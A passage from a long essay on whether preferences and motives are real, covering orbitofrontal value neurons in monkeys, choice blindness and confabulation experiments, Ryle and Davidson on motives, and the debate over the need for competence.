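She prefers B to A because B is nearer and the rents are close. She prefers C to B for the same reason. But she prefers A to C because A is £80 cheaper. No utility function fits these choices, although an observer who knows her rule can predict them all. Hayden and Niv describe a similar rule, the "priority heuristic", which compares options on one feature at a time and stops as soon as one option is clearly better. It reproduces several well-known anomalies in how people choose between gambles, without calculating a value for anything. That does not prove that people follow it, since different processes can produce the same choices. But in laboratory studies where people have to uncover the information they want, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, as they would if they used such a rule.

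The motives behind preferences can be real even if the preferences are constructed. The students wanted to win money and not to lose it, and both wants affected their answers in regular ways. But they apparently had no fixed rate of exchange between a better chance and a bigger prize, just as Dennett's customer wanted baked beans but no particular number of them until the waiter asked. The woman can likewise want to see her brother and want to save her bus fare, even if, until she has to decide, no fact about her settles how large a fare would keep her at home.

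### Neurons that follow the value of juice

If people choose by comparing options on a single scale, neuroscientists should be able to find that scale in the brain. *Representations of Value in the Brain* describes the excitement when researchers began to find activity that correlated with value. In 2006, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported neurons with such activity in the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys, which lies just above the eyes.

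In experiments of this type, a monkey chooses between varying amounts of two juices, A and B. Suppose it usually prefers A, but will switch if the experimenter offers enough B. The experimenters fit a curve to its choices:

probability of choosing B = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B/q_A))

Here q_A and q_B are the amounts offered, and Φ is a standard S-shaped curve that passes through one half at zero. The monkey is therefore indifferent when q_B/q_A equals exp(−a₀/a₁). If a₀ is −2.2 and a₁ is 2, a drop of A is worth about three drops of B. If offered six drops of B for each drop of A, the monkey would choose B about 92 per cent of the time.

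The experimenters then look for neurons whose firing varies with these values. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes three groups: neurons that follow the value of one of the juices on offer, neurons that follow which juice the monkey chooses, and neurons that follow the value of the chosen juice. A neuron in the last group would respond equally when the monkey chooses one drop of A or three drops of B, so its firing doesn't simply reflect taste or volume.

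Brain scans suggest that people have something similar. According to *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and neighbouring areas varies with amounts of money, the pleasantness of smells and the attractiveness of faces. In one study it cites, activity in part of this region tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for a look at attractive faces.

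### Hayden and Niv's objections

Hayden and Niv accept these correlations but doubt that they are evidence of value. By value they mean a single number for a thing's worth, on a scale shared by all goods, that does not depend on what else is available. They are concerned with how much an animal wants something, not how much it likes it. The abstract of their 2020 preprint, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does economic value reside in the brain?* (2020), proposed that the brain does not represent value. The published paper proposes only that the brain does not use such values for choice by default. Hayden and Niv allow that people may calculate values when they need to.

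One of their objections is that a valuable reward also attracts attention, arouses the animal and makes it move more vigorously, so a neuron that followed any of these would seem to follow value. They also note that most neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex show no relation to value, while some fire less as value rises. Perhaps the neurons only register which option is present. If a neuron fired at a different, arbitrary rate for each of three options, those rates could come in six orders. They would rise with value in one order and fall with it in another, so a third of such neurons would seem to follow value by chance. This objection is less persuasive when experimenters vary the amounts in many steps, because arbitrary responses would rarely match value at every step.

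Another objection is that the neurons' responses depend on context. In an early experiment, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think that such neurons may signal a preference between the two options rather than the value of either one. But *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation* reports that the neurons adjust their sensitivity to the range of values on offer, while the monkey's preferences stay the same. Its explanation is that a later stage of the decision corrects for the adjustment. If so, the brain can still recover the value from the adjusted signal.

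Hayden and Niv propose a test of whether neurons encode value on a common scale. If neurons do, they should respond to a new combination of two pictures, each signalling 0.1 millilitres of juice, as they do to a single picture signalling 0.2. As far as Hayden and Niv knew, nobody had tried this. It is a good test because we would not expect a neuron that only recognized particular pictures to respond the same way in both cases.

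Hayden and Niv also ask for neurons that track value when it differs from preference. Experimenters can make people prefer an item just by directing their attention to it, and activity in the orbitofrontal cortex then changes too. Hayden and Niv treat this as a change in preference without a change in value. Somebody could equally say that the person now values the item more, and Hayden and Niv admit that they have no independent way to decide between the two descriptions. The problem is then how to distinguish value from preference, which gives no particular reason to doubt that the neurons encode value.

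Their alternative is that animals learn directly which actions to take. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An animal could learn always to take the third, so that its tendencies to take the four actions were 0, 0, 1 and 0. It would get as much juice as possible, but nobody could tell from its tendencies that the fourth action was just as good as the third or that the second was better than the first.

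One experiment supports this proposal. People learned which of two options brought a reward more often, and which of two others brought punishment less often. When they later had to choose between the worse option from the first pair and the better option from the second, they tended to choose the one from the second pair, although it sometimes brought punishment and the other sometimes brought a reward. That makes sense if they had learned to choose one and avoid the other. But they might instead have stored a value for each option relative to its own pair. Besides, one of the learning models that Hayden and Niv discuss includes a "critic", which estimates the total future reward from each situation and corrects the animal's tendencies. That model has no separate value for each action, but rewards must still be on a common scale for the critic to add them up.

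### Changing a monkey's choices

*Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and colleagues, 2020) tested whether changing the activity of these neurons changes what monkeys choose. In the first experiment, two monkeys saw two offers of juice one after the other. A strong current through the orbitofrontal cortex during one offer made them favour the other, and a current during the second offer also made their choices more variable. Ballesta and colleagues think the current interfered with the monkeys' valuation of the offer they were looking at. However, a current that only distracted the monkeys could have produced a similar result.

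Their second experiment is harder to explain that way. They wanted to raise the value of one juice, but the neurons for different juices are mixed together, so any current affects both. They got round this by using the neurons' adjustment to the range of values. If a neuron's firing is proportional to V/R, where V is the value on offer and R is the range of values in that session, then extra firing e has the same effect as extra value

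e × R

Suppose that, leaving out a constant, each group of neurons fires in proportion to the value of its juice, which ranges from 0 to 3 for juice A and from 0 to 6 for juice B. A weak current that adds a tenth of the maximum firing to both groups then has the same effect as adding 0.3 to the value of A and 0.6 to the value of B. The monkey should therefore shift towards B, even though the current changes the firing of both groups equally.

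Ballesta and colleagues tested this in 97 sessions with two monkeys. Choices shifted towards the juice with the wider range, and the shift tended to be larger when the ranges differed more, though the correlation across sessions was modest, at about 0.34. In 33 cases the researchers left the electrode in place and ran two sessions with the same pair of juices, changing only the amounts. The shift usually changed in the predicted direction, so the electrode's position and the monkey's taste in juice cannot explain it.

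This is good evidence that some of these neurons help to determine choices and that their firing acts as a graded quantity for each juice. It is weaker evidence for a common scale, because the monkeys compared only drinks. Padoa-Schioppa told WashU Medicine, his university's medical school, that the same circuit handled every choice based on subjective preference, and probably choices of career and spouse. The experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because a monkey could have a scale for juices even if a woman deciding between a visit and a film had no scale that covered both.

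Experiments on rodents have given conflicting results about whether economic choice depends on the orbitofrontal cortex. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that silencing the middle part of this area did not change rats' choices, and earlier work found the same for the outer part. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) found that silencing part of the area in mice made the relative value of two juices change erratically. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* concludes that rats need both this area and the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, to make economic choices.

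Differences in the animals' experience may explain some of the disagreement. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals do not need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between things whose value they have experienced directly. Perhaps the area predicts outcomes, and only some choices depend on those predictions. Other recordings in rats suggest that its value signals help the animal learn but do not directly drive its choices. Researchers have not settled the matter, and *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) still presents value as a theory of what the area represents.

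### Summary or mental state

Economists disagree about whether any of this is relevant to them. On the behaviourist view, a preference is only a summary of choices, so saying that the woman prefers her brother to the cinema just means that she would choose to visit him. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics" in 2008. They argued that discoveries about the brain cannot refute an economic theory that contains no claims about the brain.

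On the mentalist view, a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman takes it to be a person's comparison of her options in light of everything about them that matters to her. He argues that choices do not reveal preferences unless one also knows what the person believes. If the woman goes to the cinema because she thinks her brother is away, her choice does not show that she prefers a film to his company. A behaviourist could reply that she was choosing between a film and an empty flat, but this describes the options as she believed them to be, and so relies on a mental state.

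Franz Dietrich and Christian List also defend mentalism in "Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics". They compare preferences to electrons, which nobody can see but physicists accept because their best theories need them. They reject the idea that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes instead of mental states. On their view, preferences could be real even if Hayden and Niv are right that the brain does not usually choose by comparing values.

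Preference reversals cause trouble for both behaviourism and Hausman's account. A behaviourist can record without contradiction that someone chooses the safe bet and sets a higher price on the long shot. But he then has two summaries of her behaviour, and neither gives him reason to expect a particular answer if he asks in a third way. The problem for Hausman's account is that, when setting prices, some students ignored the amount they could lose, so their prices did not express an overall comparison of everything that mattered to them.

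A mentalist can explain the reversals better by giving up the single ranking and keeping the mental states. One student said that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the size of the prize when pricing. This explanation refers to what he noticed and assumes that he wanted points, but it does not need a utility function. Other people's behavior also supports it, since across the 49 pairs of bets their prices followed the size of the prize while their choices did not.

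## People who give the wrong motive for what they did

Lichtenstein and Slovic's student seems to have explained his answers about the bets correctly, but people are often much worse at explaining themselves. In several well-known experiments, participants sincerely gave false explanations of their behaviour, sometimes only seconds after acting. Some psychologists have concluded that people make up their motives when someone asks, rather than looking them up.

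### Identical stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When asked directly whether position might have affected them, virtually everyone denied it. The researchers had not planned to study position and had been trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the stockings.

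This result describes the group, so it is hard to say which individuals were wrong. Suppose the shares from left to right were 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. If position had no effect, 25 per cent would have chosen the right-most pair. Position may therefore have made the difference for as few as 15 of every 40 people who chose that pair, and the other 25 could have been right to deny its influence.

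Another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments is better evidence of where such answers come from. They gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moved the students were, yet 86 per cent of those who read it said it had increased the passage's impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards, and guessed what effect it would have had, gave almost the same answers. If the students who read it in the passage had been observing their own reactions, they should have known something that those who guessed did not. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses with general theories about what causes what. These theories are often correct, so people often explain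 themselves correctly, but a stranger with the same theories could explain their responses just as well.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that the stocking study wrongly assumed that position itself mattered. Perhaps people looked from left to right and favoured whatever they saw last. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suggested that shoppers hold off on choosing the first things they see. If so, a woman who denied caring about position was telling the truth. But if she said she chose her stockings for their finer knit, she still left out the habit that led her to them. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences in general.

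### A shovel for the chicken shed

The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied people in whom an experimenter could know what had caused a particular act. Surgeons had cut the fibres joining their brain hemispheres to control epilepsy. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech. It receives visual information from the right of the point they are looking at, while the right hemisphere receives it from the left and mainly controls the left hand.

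Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described one such patient, P.S., in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right, then asked him to point to pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had not seen the snow. In a similar test, the experimenters showed a patient's right hemisphere the word "walk". He got up, and when they asked where he was going, he said he wanted to get a Coke.

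Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving an explanation without knowing the facts. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter" that makes sense of whatever the person does. The evidence comes from very few split-brain patients, because the right hemisphere can seldom read well enough to follow a written command. In these patients, the hemisphere that speaks had also lost access to information it has in most people. The experiments therefore show that someone can explain an action fluently without knowing its cause, but not how often people with intact brains do so.

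### The switched photograph

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got healthy people to explain choices they had not made. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had picked it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

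The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked and analysed the remaining 354 switched trials. People noticed the switch at once in 46 of them, or 13 per cent. The total was no more than 26 per cent even when it included switches that people claimed to have noticed when questioned afterwards. Switches between dissimilar faces were no easier to notice than switches between similar ones. When the researchers described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to those who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have spotted it. Johansson and colleagues named the effect "choice blindness".

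Some people justified their choice by a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when they were now holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Raters who did not know which trials were switched found that people explained choices they had not made with as much emotion, detail and certainty as the choices they had made.

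Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this similarity, that people normally make up their reasons and anyone who thinks a particular report is truthful has to argue for it. That goes beyond the evidence. If cashiers can't tell forged banknotes from genuine ones, that is no reason to think most banknotes are forged. Comparing the reasons people give with their other choices would be more informative. If a man really chose a woman for her dark hair, as he says, he should have tended to choose the darker-haired woman in the other pairs too.

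Other researchers have found the same effect, although the detection rate varies. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that 60 people detected about 34 per cent of switches between neutral faces and 18 per cent of switches between sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, the researchers altered participants' earlier ratings instead of switching photographs, and participants detected 107 of 264 changes (40.5 per cent). In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) asked supermarket shoppers to choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly swapped the contents of the containers. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when one jam was cinnamon-apple and the other was bitter grapefruit.

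### Noticing and keeping quiet

Some people may notice the switch and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer and 23 who chose between faces. The computer showed each person the wrong picture eight times. Afterwards, the researchers explained the switches and asked people to pick out the switched pairs. People picked out 115 of the 138 colour photograph switches they had not clearly reported at the time, but only 20 of the 68 face switches. Combining the two experiments, Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5 per cent of the switches they did not report.

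Participants' pupils also widened when the wrong picture appeared, as happens when people are surprised, even if they said nothing. Some said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others took the wrong pictures to be part of the experiment. Ten people in the photograph experiment never spoke up, and eight of them said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them. They knew what they had chosen but were going along with what they took to be the task, which is itself a motive.

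This is good evidence that people's silence makes choice blindness look more common than it is, but the figure of 65.5 per cent depends mostly on the colour photographs. With faces, the material that Johansson and colleagues used, people made 124 picks, and 44 of these were pairs that nobody had switched, so some of the 20 correct picks may have been lucky guesses. Grassi and colleagues think that people had forgotten many of the faces by then. It is also easier to blame a mistake on a computer than on a photograph that someone has just handed over. Reluctance to speak up cannot explain everything, because Vogel found in a thesis at Lund University that people still miss false feedback when the experimenter has told them to look for it.

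People notice more of the switches when they care about the choice or know the options well. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85 per cent of the switches. In another, people answered questions about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam, and detected almost every change to their answers.

### Reliving the choice

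Careful interviewing can also raise the detection rate. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment on faces with 30 students. After one of the choices, the interviewer handed back the photograph face down and spent between 17 and 45 minutes helping the student relive the moment of choosing. The interviewer asked what the student had looked at first, what happened next and how the student knew the decision was final, but never asked "why". When the students then turned the photographs over, they detected 20 of 25 switches (80 per cent). After the usual short question, they detected 16 of 48 (33 per cent).

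The interviewer knew which photographs were the wrong ones and might have given this away, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the questions never suggested anything about the faces. More seriously, the students spent the interview recalling the face they had chosen before they saw the wrong one, which would help them recognize a switch even if they had no idea why they had preferred the original face. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can remember more about a choice than a quick question brings out, but weaker evidence that they can discover their motives through such an interview. Students described in detail how they had decided, such as by zooming in on a mouth or imagining how the woman would react to a greeting, but there was no independent record to check these descriptions against.

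### Self-perception and the flat mind

The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which predates the experiments with switched photographs, offers an explanation for such mistakes. According to the theory, people partly work out their own attitudes as an onlooker would, by observing what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. A woman who wonders whether she likes brown bread may decide that she must, because she is always eating it. Likewise, a man holding a photograph he believes he chose may infer that he liked the face.

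Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970) that supports the theory. When people write an essay against their own opinion and believe they did so freely, their opinion tends to move towards the essay's position. Bem and McConnell asked such people what opinion they had given a week earlier. They said they had always held the new opinion, while people in a comparison group remembered their earlier opinions accurately. The essay writers had changed their minds without noticing, as one would expect if they were inferring their opinion from the essay.

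Bem thought that people infer what they feel from their behaviour mainly when the feeling is weak or ambiguous. A runner with a dry mouth, for example, can tell that he is thirsty without watching himself drink.

Nick Chater, a psychologist who has worked with Johansson and Hall, does not accept this limit. In *The Mind is Flat* (2018), he argues that people have no hidden store of beliefs and motives beneath their conscious thoughts. When people are asked why they did something, their brains improvise an answer from what is in front of them and from memories of earlier improvisations. Anna Karenina has no mind in which to look for the reason she threw herself under a train, because Tolstoy invented her. Chater thinks that a real Anna who survived would also be interpreting herself, with no hidden motive to consult. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people construct preferences between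 bets when asked, and Chater extends the idea to everything people want.

Chater relies on memories of earlier improvisations to explain why people are as consistent as they are. These memories last when nobody is asking questions, differ from person to person, and affect what people do next. A dispositionalist could say that someone with such a lasting tendency has a motive, wherever the tendency came from. Improvisation also doesn't explain why the mouse starts drinking when a light activates its thirst neurons, since the mouse never gives reasons for what it does.

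An improvised preference can also become a lasting one. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall, Chater and colleagues (2013) had people choose between the same faces a second time. If the faces had been switched after the first choice, people were more likely to choose the one they had originally rejected. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) also describes an increased preference for the substituted option within seconds. So a man who says he prefers the dark-haired woman may be misdescribing the choice he just made and still correctly predicting his next one.

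### Causes that are not motives

The fact that people can be wrong about their motives does not show that they have real ones, because an explanation is also wrong if the act had a cause that was not a motive. Nisbett and Wilson asked 81 students to memorize pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later to name a detergent. Memorizing such pairs doubled the average rate at which students gave the answers the experimenters hoped to prompt, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students said that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box. If a student said "Tide" because he had been thinking of the ocean, his explanation was wrong, but that thought was a cause of his answer, not a motive he had overlooked. Similarly, if nothing in particular led someone to choose one pair of stockings over another, any reason she gave for preferring it was false, but she had not missed a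 true one.

The people in these experiments also had motives that nobody disputes. The woman looking at stockings wanted to answer the interviewer's question, and P.S. wanted to do the task. These motives explain why they responded at all, while the order of the stockings and the snowy scene explain which response they gave. Motivation is supposed to both energize and direct behaviour, and the experimenters mostly misled people about its direction, in situations where little depended on which option they chose.

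Even the choice of stockings may have had a motive. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding, which people introspect, with the causes of that process. A woman might correctly report that one pair seemed softer without knowing that its position made it seem so. She would then have acted from a desire for good stockings and a belief that these were the best, as folk psychology describes. The only thing she wouldn't have known is where the belief came from. Or she might have reached for the last pair out of habit and found it soft only when she had to defend her choice. Interviewers could look for a difference between these two cases by asking some people to rate each pair before they knew they would have to choose.

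Nisbett and Wilson themselves rely on the existence of motives. They cite an experiment by Philip Zimbardo and colleagues in which people took a second series of electric shocks. The experimenter gave some of them a good reason to continue by saying the research was important. The rest had only the experimenter's idle curiosity as a reason, and this second group learned better during the shocks and showed weaker skin responses. The usual explanation is that they had justified continuing by deciding that the shocks were not so bad. But they did not report significantly less pain than the first group. Nisbett and Wilson took this to show that people's evaluations and motives can change without their being able to report the change. Someone who denies that such states exist can't use the experiment this way, because on that view people had no such states to report.

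### The brittle glass and the cracked plate

Philosophers disagree about whether a motive has to be a cause. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle denied that a motive is an inner event that sets off an act. He thought that explaining a boast by vanity was like explaining a broken window by the brittleness of the glass rather than by the stone that hit it. Calling the glass brittle means that it would break if something struck it, not that a second event helped to break it. Similarly, a man who boasts on meeting a stranger does so from vanity if he is the kind of man who does whatever he thinks will win admiration whenever he sees a chance.

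On this account, it is not surprising that people mistake their own motives. To discover his vanity, the man has to notice a pattern in his behaviour, and his friends may notice it long before he does. Ryle thought people discover their own long-term motives the same way they discover other people's, and Bem later proposed something similar.

Davidson objected in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not do it for that reason. In one of his examples, someone wants to save Charlie pain and also wants him out of the way. Both are real wants that favour the same act, but the person may be wrong about which one he acted on. Davidson argued that the reason someone acts on is the one that caused the act. He knew of no other satisfactory account of the "because" in "she did it because she wanted to".

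The point is clearer if we suppose that the patient who got up to fetch a Coke really was thirsty. Ryle's formula then seems to fit, because he had a reason to get up, he got up, and he is the kind of man who fetches a drink when thirsty. But if he would have stayed in his chair had the experimenters not shown him the word "walk", his explanation was false even though his thirst was real. Davidson can say that it was false because the thirst did not cause him to get up.

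A defender of Ryle could answer that the patient was exercising a different disposition, a readiness to do what the experimenters asked. He would have got up even with a full glass beside him, and another command would have produced a different act. That seems right, but it identifies the relevant disposition by what would have made a difference to the act, which is the interventionist test for a cause. Davidson allowed that a motive could be a condition rather than an event. He pointed out that people often name conditions as causes, as when they say that a plate broke because it had a crack, though he thought that some event must also have set off the break. So the two views can agree that a motive is a lasting condition of a person. Davidson's view better explains how someone can cite a motive she really has and still be wrong about why she acted.

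Choice blindness is less of a problem for Ryle. A man who comes to prefer the dark-haired woman only after the switch did not have that disposition when he chose the blonde, so it can't explain his choice, just as a window's becoming brittle on Tuesday can't explain why it broke on Monday.

Davidson's argument does not guarantee that every act has one true motive. Suppose either of the two wants about Charlie would have been enough by itself. Removing one would leave the act unchanged, so neither would count as a cause under a simple test of what made a difference. Perhaps only one was active at the time, in which case evidence from inside the person might reveal it. If both were active, asking which was the real one would be a mistake.

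### When to believe an explanation

These experiments give us good reason not to treat people as authorities on their own motives. Someone's confidence is weak evidence that her explanation is true, especially if the options were nearly equal, she cared little about the result, or the real cause was something nobody expects to matter. The experiments are much weaker evidence that motives don't exist. The experimenters could show that people were wrong only because they knew something about what really happened, such as which card they had switched or what word the right hemisphere had seen. To show that motives are only stories, they would have to change what people want and find that this never changes what they do, but researchers have found that changing thirst does change behavior.

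The same reasoning applies to the woman who takes the bus to her brother's flat. If she says she is going to see him, her neighbour can test this by telling her that her brother is away and seeing whether she still goes. If she says she is visiting out of affection and not to borrow money, her statement is weaker evidence, because she would take the same bus for either reason and affection is the more flattering one. The neighbour would learn more by watching whether she keeps visiting after someone else has lent her the money.

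## The need for competence: a dispute among motivation researchers

Psychologists often explain people's behaviour by motives that those people never mention. Suppose a girl spends an hour on a puzzle that nobody asked her to solve, and says afterwards that it was fun. A psychologist might say she has a need for competence. People can be wrong about why they acted, so her explanation doesn't settle why she did it, but the psychologist's explanation needs evidence too.

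In 1959 the psychologist Robert White defined competence as an organism's capacity to deal effectively with its surroundings. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan proposed in 1985 that people have a basic psychological need for it, which leads them to seek feelings of mastery and success. Psychologists use this need to explain behaviour that hunger and thirst don't explain, such as monkeys working at puzzles, animals exploring places that offer no clear reward, and people studying a subject for years and seeking out positive feedback. Deci and Ryan also expect that people whose need is satisfied will do more things for their own sake, without pay or other incentives, and have greater well-being.

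In *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, Murayama and Jach (2025) argue that the need for competence does not directly cause behaviour. They make the same argument about all "high-level motivation constructs", the broad motives, such as the need to belong and the achievement motive, that psychologists posit to explain many complex behaviours. They chose the need for competence as their main example because it is so widely accepted. In September 2023, a Google Scholar search for it returned 19,800 results. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries and a response.

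### The black box

A psychologist can explain why the girl kept at the puzzle by saying that people have a basic motivation to master their environment. Murayama and Jach accept that this does more than restate what she did, because it also predicts that she will explore a new playground and ask questions about it, even if nobody has seen her do either. They therefore don't repeat Skinner's complaint that such explanations are circular. They object that psychologists use the need to explain behaviour without explaining the need itself, which they call the black-box problem. Nobody has described what the need is or how it produces an hour's work on a puzzle.

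Explaining behavior by a need for competence can lead to a regress. If the girl acts because something inside her is motivated to seek mastery, one can ask what motivates that inner thing, and a second inner motivator would need a third. Murayama and Jach worry most that psychologists may stop investigating because the explanation sounds complete. They think it sounds complete because it resembles explanations by hunger. "She ate because she was hungry" means that her body was short of food. "She explored because she needs competence" has the same form, but nobody has found a corresponding shortage in the body.

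Not knowing how something works is a good reason to investigate it, but it isn't evidence that the thing has no effects. In their own comparison with medicine, Murayama and Jach point out that doctors save lives with many drugs whose workings nobody understands, and that understanding them would lead to better drugs. The more important difference between a drug and a need is that a doctor knows which drug she gave and can give it to some patients and withhold it from others, while nobody can give a pupil a measured dose of the need for competence.

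### Where one need ends and another begins

Psychologists define needs such as the need for competence by the behaviours they explain, so they have trouble distinguishing them from related concepts. The need for competence is close to self-efficacy (a person's belief that she can control what happens to her) and self-esteem. It is also unclear whether this need is part of the motivation to do things for their own sake or a separate source of it. Murayama and Jach think researchers can settle such questions only by appealing to what the theory's originator said.

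Statistics are of limited help here. If a questionnaire about competence predicted exam marks better than a questionnaire about self-esteem does alone, that would show that the two questionnaires measure different things, but not how the two motives differ.

The problem becomes serious when researchers try to measure an effect. Suppose pupils who feel competent score ten marks more in a maths exam than pupils who don't, but only three more when the pupils being compared have the same self-esteem. If self-esteem is a separate influence on marks, researchers should hold it fixed and report an effect of three. If self-esteem is part of having the need for competence satisfied, holding it fixed removes some of what they wanted to measure, and ten is the better figure. Testing more pupils would make both figures more precise but wouldn't show which to use.

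### A system that finds information rewarding

Murayama and Jach want psychologists to describe the processes that produce the behaviour. They illustrate this with a framework that Murayama published in 2022, in which an agent notices a gap in its knowledge and estimates how rewarding the missing information would be. If the estimate is high enough, the agent looks for the information. Finding it feels rewarding, which leads the agent to value similar information more. The agent also now knows more, and because people who know more about a subject tend to notice more that they don't know, it finds new gaps and starts again.

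The framework does not specify formulas, but a simple version shows how the search could continue. The value that the girl places on answers about beetles could rise with each rewarding answer, just as a cue gains value in the standard learning theory. Suppose also that each answer raises k new questions on average. If she begins with one question, then after n answers the number still open is

1 + n(k − 1)

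If k is 2, she has 11 open questions after ten answers, but if k is one half, she runs out of questions after two. An observer might say that a girl with the higher k had a strong need to master the subject and a girl with the lower k did not, even though both valued each answer equally.

Nothing in this system represents a need for competence. An agent built this way would nevertheless keep expanding its knowledge as if it wanted mastery, and some researchers have put models of this kind into robots to reproduce how infants explore. Murayama and Jach conclude that the need is an emergent property, which here means a regularity in what the whole system does that corresponds to none of its parts. People notice the regularity and call it a motivation. They cite a similar result from 1996, when Thomas Shultz and Mark Lepper built a model that reproduced experiments on cognitive dissonance without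 giving it any motive to be consistent. (Psychologists usually explain those experiments by such a motive.)

The framework explains exploration and lasting interest separately, while the need for competence covers both. The girl explores because she finds information rewarding, but she studies beetles for years because each answer leads to more questions. A child could therefore explore widely without staying with any one subject. A psychologist who knew only that the child had a strong need for competence would have no reason to expect this.

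The framework might also predict some behaviour that a need for mastery does not. *Exploring novelty to unpack the black-box of motivation* (Bunzeck and Haesler, 2025) describes models that treat novelty as a reward. These can explain why an agent keeps seeking novelty even when the novelty is random. Researchers call this the "noisy-TV" problem, because a screen full of static is always new. Watching static makes nobody more competent, so if people get stuck watching it, a taste for novelty explains their behaviour better than a need for mastery does. But an agent rewarded only for improving its predictions would soon turn away from the static. The framework does not specify which kind of information is rewarding, so it does not yet predict whether people would keep watching.

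André and Baumeister (2025), in *Motivation needs cognition but is not just about cognition*, think this omission is the approach's central weakness. People are aware that they don't know the telephone numbers of distant strangers or the middle names of thousands of dead people, but hardly anyone wants to find out. André and Baumeister argue that information is rewarding only if the person wants it, so the framework has to assume the motivation it was meant to explain. They also doubt that it could cover desires for sex, power or money. A couple's desire for sex, they write, is not usually an attempt to fill a gap in their knowledge.

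Murayama and Jach had already conceded much of this. They said that the framework does not cover the need to belong, and that one could describe it as assuming a motivation to seek rewarding information. Ozgan and Allen (2025), in *Motivational whack-a-mole*, therefore suspect that Murayama and Jach have replaced one large black box with several smaller ones.

That would still be progress. A regress is harmless if each step relies on something simpler than the last and the steps eventually end. Placing a value on facts about beetles is simpler than needing competence. Further down, researchers would reach behavior such as turning to look at a sudden movement, which few people would explain by a motive. But this doesn't answer André and Baumeister's question of why people want some information and not the rest. Murayama and Jach reply that evolution has made certain things feel rewarding,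 and that researchers are using simulations to find out why. Until the simulations produce results, the framework is better at explaining how an interest grows than where it came from.

### Goals that serve other goals

Murayama and Jach's framework treats information as rewarding in itself, but people often want it for some further purpose. A woman with a brother across town may look up the bus timetable because she wants to see him, and she would lose interest in it if he moved in next door. In *When unpacking the black box of motivation invites three forms of reductionism*, Moors (2025) objects that the framework neglects such cases. In her own theory, people pursue lower goals because they expect them to serve higher ones. Someone who wants to be popular and thinks she isn't can buy nicer clothes, give up the goal or persuade herself that she is popular already. Each response would remove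 the mismatch between her goal and her view of herself, and an explanation that mentioned only her interest in clothes would miss this.

Moors also suggests that competence might be the goal of achieving one's other goals, whatever they are. That would explain why it seems to be present in everything people do, since anyone who wants something has a reason to be good at getting it. This explanation fits the girl with the puzzle less well, because she had no further use for the solution.

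Murayama and Jach reply that they don't want to abolish higher-level explanations, but they doubt that the brain sends out a general instruction to be competent that shapes particular goals. Evolution could have shaped the particular processes directly. They cite research suggesting that no single brain area or system is dedicated to any one type of motivation. If this claim covers every motive, the neurons that make mice thirsty are evidence against it, but nobody has found comparable neurons for competence.

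Other commentators thought that psychologists had opened the box long ago. Heckhausen and Rheinberg (2025), in *Don't throw motivation out with the black box*, gave the example of achievement motivation theory. In the version that John Atkinson published in 1957, success is worth more the less likely it is, so for someone who hopes for success, a task with probability of success P has an attraction proportional to

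P × (1 − P)

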